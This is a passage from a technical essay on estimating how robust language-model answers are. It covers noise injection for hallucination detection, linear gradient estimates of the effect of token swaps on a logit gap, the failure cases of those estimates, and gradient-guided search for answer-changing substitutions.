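*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) randomly perturbs the model's hidden units while it generates several answers. Disagreement between the answers reflects uncertainty about the weights as well as the randomness of sampling. The method measures how the answers respond to finite changes inside the model, so it needs no derivatives.

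We can't rank all these methods against each other because their tests used different models, questions and definitions of an error. Ostmeier et al. and Wen et al. compared their measures with output probabilities on the same answers, but they tested each measure separately. A better test would predict errors from the probabilities alone, then add the derivative measure and see whether predictions improve on new questions.

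### What does a derivative say about swapping words?

Text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. The smallest possible edit replaces, inserts or deletes a whole token, whereas J describes tiny changes to embeddings. If an edit replaces a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′, the linear estimate of the change in the logit gap is

w·(e′ − e),

where w is the gradient of the gap with respect to that token's embedding. One backward pass gives w for every token in the prompt. For a prompt of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this is enough to estimate the effects of 6.4 million swaps, with one dot product each.

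The estimate can overstate or understate reliability because e′ − e isn't small. Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates and the current token is at (0, 0). If the gap is 1 − 2e₁², its gradient there is zero, so the estimate predicts that no swap will change the answer. But replacing the token with one at (1, 0) lowers the gap to −1 and changes the answer. If the gap is 1 − 10e₂ instead, the boundary is only 0.1 away, but no swap can reach it if no other token in the vocabulary has a positive second coordinate.

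Distance between embeddings doesn't measure difference in meaning either. "Increase" and "decrease" appear in similar sentences and may have similar embeddings, but swapping them should often change the answer. In those cases, a model that gave the same answer after the swap would be stable but wrong on at least one of the two inputs.

The noisy embeddings that Wen and colleagues use generally don't belong to any token, so their noise doesn't correspond to a change of words. They justify it by showing that the model still writes coherent, relevant text from these embeddings. That makes the noise a reasonable way to probe the model's reasoning, but their scores don't measure whether an answer would stay the same if the prompt were paraphrased. Many paraphrases also change the number of tokens, and no derivative describes that change, because J only compares inputs of the same length.

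One can often test swaps directly. If each of 50 tokens has 10 acceptable replacements, there are 500 single swaps, and one can run the model on all of them. There are about 10⁵² combinations, which is too many to run, but one can use the gradient to choose which ones to try. If one of them changes an answer that should have stayed the same, that proves an error, even if the linear estimate was poor. A harmful combination may still exist if the search finds none.

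If a model always picks the most likely next token, a small perturbation has no effect on the text until it changes the top choice at some position, after which everything that follows may be different. The distance to the nearest change in the text is therefore the smallest of the distances for its individual tokens. But that change may not affect the answer. In the football puzzle, the logit gap is only 0.13 between "At" and "After" but 1.25 between "left" and "right", so a perturbation might easily change the first word of the sentence and leave the wrong answer as it was.
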